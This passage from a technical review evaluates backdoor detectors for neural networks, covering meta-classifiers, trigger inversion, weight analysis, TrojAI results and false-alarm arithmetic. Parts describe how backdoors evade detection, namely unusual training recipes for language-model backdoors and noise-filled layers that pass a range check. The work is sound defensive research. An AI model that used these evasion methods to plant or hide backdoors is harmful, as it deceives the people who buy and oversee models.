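| 2 | −0.80 | 6.93 | 50.2% | −0.24 | 3.14 | 50.0% |
| 3 | −0.36 | 8.33 | 50.0% | 0.03 | 8.09 | 52.3% |
| 4 | −3.46 | 5.60 | 50.0% | −2.90 | 8.57 | 50.0% |
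| 5 | −4.39 | 1.60 | 50.0% | −3.26 | 7.64 | 50.0% |

The typical test model scored far above the reference threshold, so the meta-classifiers must have flagged almost every model, clean ones included. That gives an accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing, though the verdicts were not random. The best result in the table is 268 correct verdicts out of 512. If that meta-classifier caught all 256 backdoored models, it passed only 12 of the 256 clean ones.

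The AUC gives no hint of this. Suppose the mismatch adds the same amount $c$ to every score. For a random backdoored model with score $s_b$ and a random clean one with score $s_c$,

$$P(s_b + c > s_c + c) = P(s_b > s_c)$$

so the AUC does not change. For example, let the clean reference models score between −8 and −6, the backdoored ones between −3 and −1, and the threshold be −4.5. If the supplier's models all score 15 points higher, the clean ones score between 7 and 9 and the backdoored ones between 12 and 14. The AUC is 100% in both groups, but the old threshold flags every one of the supplier's models. A threshold of 10.5 would separate them perfectly, but the defender can't find it without labelled models from the same supplier.

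A conformal threshold, which is set from the clean reference models alone, would also have been far too low. When a meta-classifier separates clean from backdoored reference models well, the highest clean scores lie just below the median of the whole set.

The scores moved because the two sets of models were trained differently. The reference models trained for 100 epochs on 2% of the data, and the test models for 4 epochs on 50%. With 100 images per update, both schedules come to 1,000 weight updates on CIFAR-10, but the test models saw far more distinct images and learned the task much better.

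### Training clean models for longer

Qiu and colleagues then changed the recipe of the CIFAR-10 test models, one setting at a time, without changing the meta-classifier. With the original recipe, the AUC for patch triggers was 96%. It fell to about 50% when the clean test models trained for 8 epochs instead of 4. When the backdoored models trained for 1 epoch instead of 4, the AUC for blended triggers fell to 65%.

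Training the clean models with smaller batches or more data also lowered the AUC, as did training the backdoored models with larger batches or less data. Each change alters the number of weight updates. Clean models get 1,000 updates in the original recipe, 2,000 with 8 epochs, and 3,125 with batches of 32 pictures.

These tests are somewhat unfair to MNTD because they changed only one group's recipe at a time, and real suppliers don't systematically train clean models for longer than backdoored ones. In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues used the same recipe for both groups. They trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored models with a larger architecture, VGG11, on all the CIFAR-10 training data to convergence. They then repeated the comparison with clean models trained for twice as long.

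| Clean models | Backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Median score, clean | Median score, backdoored | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs | 50 epochs | 80.02% | 46.83 | 45.18 | 43.2% |
| 100 epochs | 50 epochs | 80.65% | 82.86 | 45.18 | 13.3% |

With 20 models of each kind, a score with no predictive value would usually give an AUC between 32% and 68%, so 43.2% is consistent with chance. The meta-classifier could not rank well-trained models even when both groups were trained with the same recipe.

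An AUC of 13.3% means that the clean model scored higher in about 87% of pairs, which is too often to be chance. Besides having no backdoor, the clean models had trained for longer, so the meta-classifier was in effect a fairly good detector of training length. Reversing its score would not fix it, because the same kind of meta-classifier had an AUC of 96% in the intended direction on the small networks with the original recipe.

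Qiu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the triggers in the backdoored reference models mostly worked, although the reference models were poor classifiers. Only the backdoored ones had learned something well, so the meta-classifier could separate them from the clean ones by detecting signs of thorough training, which a well-trained clean model also shows.

The published code also uses a model's raw class scores instead of its probabilities. Raw scores tend to keep growing during training even after accuracy stops improving. This may be why the median score of the clean VGG11 models rose from 47 to 83 while their accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, though Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

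The VGG11 experiment changed both the architecture and the amount of training, so it does not isolate the effect of either. *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from a different group than CSO's, provides a partial check. It trained MNTD on good reference models that had almost as much data as the supplier's. On architectures in the reference set, MNTD's AUC against sticker triggers was between 0.87 and 0.97 for traffic signs but only about 0.7 for CIFAR-10. Well-trained reference models therefore seem to remove much of the problem for traffic signs and less of it for CIFAR-10.

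### Backdoors planted with an unusual recipe

A supplier who wants to hide a backdoor can choose an unusual training recipe. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan et al., 2024) tests this on text models by varying the training intensity, which is the combination of poisoning share, learning rate and number of epochs. In the conservative recipe, the attacker poisons few examples, uses a small learning rate and stops as soon as the backdoor works. The aggressive recipe uses a large learning rate and more epochs. Both made backdoors significantly harder to detect than the default recipe used in existing benchmarks.

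The result for the conservative recipe is easy to understand, because that recipe leaves a weaker trace. The aggressive recipe's result is more surprising, since a stronger backdoor should be easier to find. It suggests that the detectors had adapted to features of moderately trained backdoors. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences with more than 3,000 experiments of its own, likewise found that a defence's effectiveness varies substantially with the evaluation setup.

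Xu and colleagues tested the randomised version of MNTD against informed attackers, and its AUC averaged about 90%. They describe no change to the attacker's learning rate or number of epochs in these tests.

### False alarms from a lower learning rate

The training recipe can also cause false alarms in detectors that use only clean reference models, as Khilar found with language models. His scanner compares the weight changes from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) with those in a few clean fine-tuned models. He set its threshold using held-out clean models that all had the same recipe.

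Two clean models that Khilar trained at a quarter of that learning rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. In total, the scanner flagged 2 of 6 clean models. The scanner subtracts the weight change of a clean reference model from that of the suspect, and its baseline comes from differences between two full-sized changes. A low learning rate makes the suspect's weights change less, so the difference is mostly the reference model's own change with its sign reversed, which is unlike the differences in the baseline.

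The repair is to give every model's change the same size before the subtraction. If $\Delta$ is the change in one group of weights and $m$ is the median size of that change in clean models, the scanner uses

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \frac{m}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

For example, if clean models change by 4 units and the suspect by 1, the scanner multiplies the suspect's change by 4. With this rescaling, it flagged none of 6 clean models and still detected every backdoored model among 50 suspects. The score of a model trained at twice the usual learning rate fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

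No alarms among six clean models is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to 39%. The experiments also covered only one synthetic question-answering task and models of at most half a billion parameters. The method needs a common base model to subtract, so it does not carry over directly to image classifiers trained from random weights.

### Varying the reference set

The most direct remedy is to train reference models with many architectures, datasets and recipes. Xu and colleagues tested this for architecture, using classifiers that tell dogs from cats. For each of six architectures, they trained MNTD on reference models of the other five, with 64 models per architecture, and tested it on models of the sixth. The AUC was between 81% and 90% each time. Each AUC was measured on only 16 clean and 16 backdoored models, so it could be off by about ten points in either direction.

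Reference models can also be trained on similar data instead of the supplier's. With reference models trained on another collection of handwritten digits, MNTD's AUC on digits was at least 98.8%. For CIFAR-10, the substitute data came from ten matching classes in TinyImageNet, and the AUC fell from 92% to 83% for patch triggers and from 95% to 94% for blended ones.

Yang, Luo and colleagues got much worse results for unfamiliar architectures. They trained three detectors on 256 clean and 256 backdoored models of each of three architectures (a simple network, SENet18 and ResNet18) and tested them on three others. The table gives the AUC against sticker triggers. ULP stands for the Universal Litmus Patterns of Kolouri and colleagues.

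| Data and unseen architecture | MNTD | ULP | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, MobileNetV2 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Traffic signs, ShuffleNetV2 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Traffic signs, EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ShuffleNetV2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Their detector, ArcGen, adds two layers that transform the suspect's output before the detector sees it. During training, a second network tries to guess the architecture from the transformed output $e$, and the layers learn to make it fail. If $b$ is the model's true status and $a$ its architecture, the queries and the new layers minimise

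$$\ell_{\text{backdoor}}(e, b) - \ell_{\text{architecture}}(e, a)$$

The second term rewards outputs that make the architecture hard to identify. Every fifth epoch, a separate step makes the outputs more similar across models with the same trigger and target class but different architectures. When Yang, Luo and colleagues removed both kinds of alignment and kept the extra layers, the AUC on the MobileNetV2 traffic-sign models fell from 0.94 to 0.59, about the same as plain MNTD.

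The choice of reference architectures matters more than their number. In eight trials on traffic signs, each with a different reference set, ArcGen's AUC for EfficientNetB0 was 0.49 and 0.62 with the two sets that lacked MobileNetV2, and between 0.73 and 0.90 with the six that included it. EfficientNetB0 uses the same kind of building block as MobileNetV2, so the reference set probably needs an architecture similar to the suspect model's. A set of two architectures that included MobileNetV2 gave a higher AUC for EfficientNetB0 than a set of three without it (0.83 against 0.62).

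This does not fully explain the difference between the two papers, because MobileNet had no close relative in Xu and colleagues' reference set, yet their detector still reached 88% on it. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) also reports that its detector, BPROM, worked well on suspect MobileNetV2 models with only ResNet18 reference models, and that about 20 reference models were enough. How well a detector transfers to other architectures seems to depend on what it measures as well as on its reference set.

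Detection is harder when the reference models differ from the suspect models in both architecture and data. When the ArcGen reference models were trained on ten ImageNet classes and the suspect models on ten different ones, the AUC for detecting sticker triggers on three transformer models fell from 0.80–0.88 to 0.73–0.81.

A varied reference set does not settle the threshold either. On CIFAR-10, ArcGen's AUC was at least 0.85 for five of the six architectures, but only 0.80 overall. The overall figure appears to come from ranking the models of all architectures in one list. If so, scores still sit at different levels for different architectures, and one threshold can't suit them all.

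When the clean reference models come from a mixture of training recipes, a conformal threshold guarantees the false positive rate only as an average over that mixture. Suppose the defender covers three architectures, three learning rates and three training lengths, or 27 recipes. If clean models from one recipe always raise an alarm and those from the others never do, the average rate is 3.7%, but a buyer whose supplier used that one recipe gets a false alarm on every clean model. Giving each recipe its own threshold at the 5% level would take 19 clean models per recipe, or 513 in total.

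### Normalising scores

Normalising removes differences unrelated to backdoors, as Khilar's rescaling did for the learning rate, but it can also remove evidence of a backdoor. Khilar tried dividing the score of each part of the network by the highest score that a clean model produced there. With this change, the scanner correctly named part of the trigger phrase in 3 of 8 ordinary backdoored models, down from 8 of 8. Parts of the network that change a lot in fine-tuning have both high clean scores and strong trigger signals, so dividing by the clean scores weakened the trigger signals. The highest clean score was also an unreliable reference, because it differed by a factor of two to three between two clean models.

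Some scores also depend less on the model's size or training than others. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two detectors for adapters, small sets of weights added to a language model. One examines the adapter's weights, and the other checks the model's behaviour on test prompts. The behavioural detector's thresholds, set on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, also worked on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The weight-based detector failed on the larger model, where none of the 19 weight measurements had an AUC above 0.70 and the best one caught 9 of 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold with no false alarms. These figures are rough because there were only four clean adapters.

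### Matching the supplier's recipe

A defender who knows the supplier's recipe can train the reference models with it. Suppliers often state the architecture, dataset and number of epochs. This removes most of the guesswork, but the defender must trust the statement and have similar data. Random variation remains even with the right recipe. In the larger language model above, the random starting weights affected the measurements more than the number of poisoned examples did.

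*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes a setting where the defender doesn't have to trust the provider's statement about how the model was trained. An authority orders a model from a provider and specifies the training recipe. The paper argues that the provider gains nothing by deviating from the recipe, since that only makes detection more likely. The authority still trains reference models with several strategies, and the paper compares a set of 28 reference models with a set of 180.

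This works for someone who commissions a model but not for someone who downloads a finished one. It also treats a departure from the recipe as evidence against the provider, so a provider who lowered the learning rate for an innocent reason could trigger the same false alarm as Khilar's two clean models.

### Declining to give a verdict

If the suspect model lies outside the range of the reference models, the defender can decline to judge it. To detect such a mismatch, the defender needs measurements that don't depend on the backdoor, such as the size of the weights or of the raw class scores. Accuracy alone can miss a mismatch. The VGG11 models trained for 50 and 100 epochs differed by 0.6 percentage points in accuracy, but their median MNTD scores differed by 36 points.

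Khilar used a range check to decide which weights to read. The check rejected parts of the network where fine-tuning had changed the weights much less than in any clean model. For models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, it rejected every part, whether or not the model had a backdoor. A defender could choose to give no verdict when the check rejects every part.

The normal range is much wider for some models than for others. In one language model, the size of clean changes stayed within about 5% of the median, but in another it ranged from 0.60 to 1.27 times the median. Khilar set the limit in proportion to the smallest clean value, so adding clean models can only loosen it.

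An attacker can also pass such a check. In experiments, Khilar filled the layers that the attacker had left untouched with random noise scaled to the normal size, and the backdoor still worked every time. The check is therefore better at protecting honest suppliers from false alarms than at catching dishonest ones. A defender who gives no verdict must still decide whether to use the model, and can ask the supplier for the training recipe or for a clean model made in the same way.

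## Error rates on large collections of clean and backdoored models

A defender can set a threshold with a few dozen reference models, but measuring a scanner's error rates takes many more models known to be clean or backdoored. For the TrojAI programme, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained such a collection and ran the tests, while contracted research teams wrote the detectors. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, which range from tiny malware classifiers to language models with nine billion parameters, and about half of which are backdoored.

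### How TrojAI tested detectors

Five rounds used image classifiers, and about half of the models in each were clean.

| Round | Date | Public training models | Test models | Held-out models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| 4 | February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| 11 | September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 |

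Teams developed their detectors on the public models and submitted them as packaged programs. The test models stayed on NIST's servers, where NIST ran each program without internet access and sent back the results. Because teams could submit about twice a day, they could still adjust a detector to the test models by trial and error, so NIST used the held-out models to check for this.

The models differed in architecture, number of classes, training settings and triggers. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the Round 3 training models as adversarially trained classifiers of invented traffic signs on road scenes. A model could have up to four triggers, and a trigger might work only on one source class, in one part of the picture or in one colour. NIST also put triggers on pictures of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the network learned the intended combination,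 not just the patch. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they could control in Round 4 allowed about 900 million different models, of which they could analyse about 300.

NIST selected the TrojAI models for accuracy, so the false alarm rates measured on them apply to well-trained networks. A poorly trained model from a supplier could cause more false alarms.

For each model, a detector gave a probability $p$ that it was backdoored. With $y = 1$ for a backdoored model and $y = 0$ for a clean one, the cross-entropy is the average over all models of

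$$-\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

A detector that gives every model a 0.5 probability of being backdoored has an average cross-entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. TrojAI (2020) set the pass mark for Round 1 at half that, 0.3465, in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*. A detector reaches it by assigning a probability of 0.71 to the correct label for every model. Giving one clean model a 0.99 probability of being backdoored adds 4.6 to the sum before averaging, more than 13 times the pass mark.

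### Scores on the image classifiers

The table shows the AUC and cross-entropy of trigger inversion detectors from three teams.

| Round | Purdue University | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 / 0.30 | not listed | not listed |
| 2 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| 3 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
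| 11 | not listed | 0.86 / 0.48 | not listed |

Indiana's detector for Round 2 ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was nine times that of always answering 0.5, so it must have given some wrong answers with very high confidence. This kind of calibration problem led the programme to make AUC its main metric.

The smaller test sets could not separate similar detectors. On the 100 held-out models of Round 1, the IceTorch team had a cross-entropy of 0.225 with a 95% margin of 0.098, and an AUC of 0.97. The Perspecta team had a cross-entropy of 0.281, which is within that margin.

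Perspecta's detectors for Rounds 1 to 4, the last three made with Purdue and Rutgers, scored about the same on test and held-out models. Their AUCs were 0.91, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90 on the test models and 0.92, 0.87, 0.91 and 0.90 on the held-out ones. The largest change in cross-entropy was in Round 2, from 0.32 to 0.38, which is enough to turn a pass into a fail. These figures come from a second-hand copy of Perspecta's notes posted on OpenI, a code-sharing site, but the copy's test scores for Rounds 1 and 4 match Purdue's in the table.

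Results were much better on the public training models than on the hidden sets. In Round 4, three early submissions by the Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. The next submission did worse than the earlier three on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it passed the round.

Performance dropped more when detectors were run on models from a different round. Reese and colleagues ran the submissions from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models of all three rounds. SRI's Round 4 detectors did well on Round 4 but not on the two earlier rounds. The Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers team's Round 2 detectors did poorly on Round 4, but some of its Round 4 detectors also did well on Round 2 and reasonably on Round 3. The method may have become more general, or the team may also have used the training models from earlier rounds.

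Reese and colleagues measured these losses with cross-entropy, which gets worse when a detector ranks models wrongly or when all its probabilities shift in the same direction. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the loss a new threshold would have recovered.

### Trigger inversion and weight analysis

TrojAI's teams mostly used either trigger inversion or weight analysis, which trains a classifier on the weights of labelled models. Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion is more powerful but slower, and that its advantage grew with model size. Weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has reference models.

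Weight analysis did better than this suggests in Round 11, the last detection round for image classifiers. The linear weight classifier reached an AUC of 0.99, against 0.96 for the next-best detector in the same comparison and 0.86 for SRI's trigger inversion. But weight-based detectors varied a lot, and one that SRI trained on histograms of the weights had an AUC of only 0.68.

The Round 11 models suited weight analysis because they started from shared pretrained networks, which lets a detector look directly at what changed.

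Two rounds on object detection, where a network locates and labels several objects in a picture, show how much weight analysis depends on its reference models. Round 10 used two architectures and one dataset, and the linear weight classifier and Purdue's trigger inversion each had an AUC of 0.96. Round 13 used several datasets, more architectures and 121 training models. The weight classifier's AUC fell to 0.52, about chance, while trigger inversion's was 0.93.

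Trigger inversion needed a faster search to be usable in these rounds. Older scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model, but Round 10 allowed ten minutes. Purdue's scanner cut the time to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most promising pairs of classes and regions of the image.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A separate competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, ran at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022. Its detection track attracted at most 18 teams, which *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) calls a very limited number. The models classified handwritten digits, traffic signs, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, and the triggers were patches or covered the whole image.

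Each of the four tasks had 250 labelled training models, half of them backdoored, and used a single architecture, so the results give little evidence about whether a threshold set for one architecture works for another. The organisers released the validation and test models without their labels, so outsiders can't count false alarms on them. Huster and colleagues instead held out a tenth of the training models in each of several trials and averaged the AUC. Each trial therefore tested 25 models, about 12 of them clean, so one false alarm would change the false positive rate by about eight percentage points.

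Another track asked teams to build backdoored networks that are hard to detect. The organisers trained a detector on the submitted networks and on clean ones, then tested how well it separated the two. This measures how often a detector misses backdoors that the attacker tries to hide, which tests on standard attacks can't measure.

*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* lists two later competitions, both held in 2023. In one, teams had to repair poisoned image classifiers, and in the other, they had to find the triggers in a single poisoned language model. Neither required teams to judge whether each model was backdoored.

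### Why the AUC is not enough

Two scanners can have the same AUC and very different detection rates at the threshold a defender would use. Suppose scanner A has an AUC of 0.90, and its scores for clean and backdoored models are normally distributed with the same spread. Scanner B scores 80% of backdoored models above every clean one, and its scores for the other 20% have the same distribution as those for clean models. Its AUC is also $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$.

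| False positive rate | Backdoors detected by A | Backdoors detected by B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 80% |

A defender who can tolerate few false alarms should choose B, even though its AUC is not higher. Purdue's detector had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.92 in Rounds 1 to 4, so the threshold matters a great deal for detectors like it.

### When few models are backdoored

In TrojAI and similar collections, about half of the models are backdoored. A buyer would normally expect far fewer. If a share $\pi$ of the scanned models is backdoored, and a scanner detects a share $d$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

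$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 1% of models are backdoored and a scanner detects 90% of them, with a false positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so 15% of its 585 alarms are correct. If the false positive rate is 0.5% and the detection rate is still 90%, there are about 50 false alarms and 65% of alarms are correct.

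| Share of models that are backdoored | Correct alarms at a 5% false positive rate | Correct alarms at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% |

The two false positive rates look almost equally good when half the models are backdoored, but when only one in 100 is, the difference between them determines whether most alarms are correct.

The same problem affects detectors that report a probability. Suppose a detector has learned on a half-backdoored collection, and it is right nine times out of ten when it answers 0.9. The odds of a backdoor are then 9 to 1. If only one model in 100 is backdoored, the odds have to be multiplied by 1/99:

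$$9 \times \frac{1}{99} = 0.091$$

This corresponds to a probability of 8%. A detector can therefore have low cross-entropy on TrojAI models and still give a buyer probabilities that are far too high.

### What a test of a scanner should report

A test should report how many clean models were scanned and how many of them were flagged. If a detector flagged 7 of the 144 clean test models in Round 4, its measured false positive rate would be 4.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 10%. If it also detected 90% of backdoored models, and one model in 100 was backdoored, between 8% and 31% of its alarms would be correct across that interval.

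Researchers also have to set the threshold before the test. If they set it afterward, just above the highest score of any clean model in the test, they will report no false alarms, whatever the true rate is.

Training enough models for a test takes a lot of computing time. Reese and colleagues say that even simpler TrojAI models, such as image classifiers, took 5 to 10 hours each to train on a fast graphics card. At that speed, training the 299 clean models needed to show a false positive rate below 1% would occupy one card for two to four months.

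Evaluations should also report results by architecture and number of classes. Reese and colleagues did this for 96 detectors from six teams that had done well enough in Round 11. One team's detectors correctly classified 95% of the ResNet50 models but only 67% of the MobileNetV2 models. Across all teams, accuracy was 76% on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on the others.

The comparison of models by number of classes is less certain than its published error margins of 1.6 and 0.5 percentage points suggest. Margins that small seem to come from treating each detector's result on the same model as separate evidence. If so, the group with few classes contains only about 29 different models. In Round 4, the effect of the number of classes also differed between teams. The comparison reports accuracy, which combines missed backdoors with false alarms, so it does not give the false positive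 rate for any architecture.

According to NIST, its public leaderboard listed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, along with a 95% confidence interval for that score, the AUC and the running time. This is part of the information a buyer needs. Picking the best of many submissions on the same test models makes the scores look slightly too good, which is another reason to use held-out models.

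Some papers publish enough counts to calculate the missing figures. The table gives the calculated figures for DFBScanner, the weight-based detector from 2026, and for ABS combined with the EX-RAY filter on polygon triggers in TrojAI's Round 2.

| Detector | Clean models flagged | False positive rate | 95% interval | Backdoors detected | Correct alarms if 1 model in 100 is backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
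| DFBScanner, main result | 2 of 210 | 0.95% | 0.1% to 3.4% | 97% | 51% |
| DFBScanner, full collection | 16 of 382 | 4.2% | 2.4% to 6.7% | 97% | 19% |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 19 of 552 | 3.4% | 2.1% to 5.3% | 72% | 17% |

DFBScanner's detection rate is almost the same in its main result and on its full collection, but the share of alarms that are correct is 51% in the main result and 19% on the full collection. Given the interval for the false positive rate, the 51% could be anywhere from 22% to about 90%. The full collection also has only about 21 clean models for each of its 18 combinations of dataset and architecture, too few to measure a separate false positive rate for each.

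Other recent tests use fewer models or report only the AUC. The 2025 comparison of detectors with and without class subspace orthogonalization used only ten clean models per image dataset. The ArcGen tests from the same year reported results by architecture, but only as AUCs. A buyer cannot work out from an AUC how many clean models of each architecture the detector would flag.
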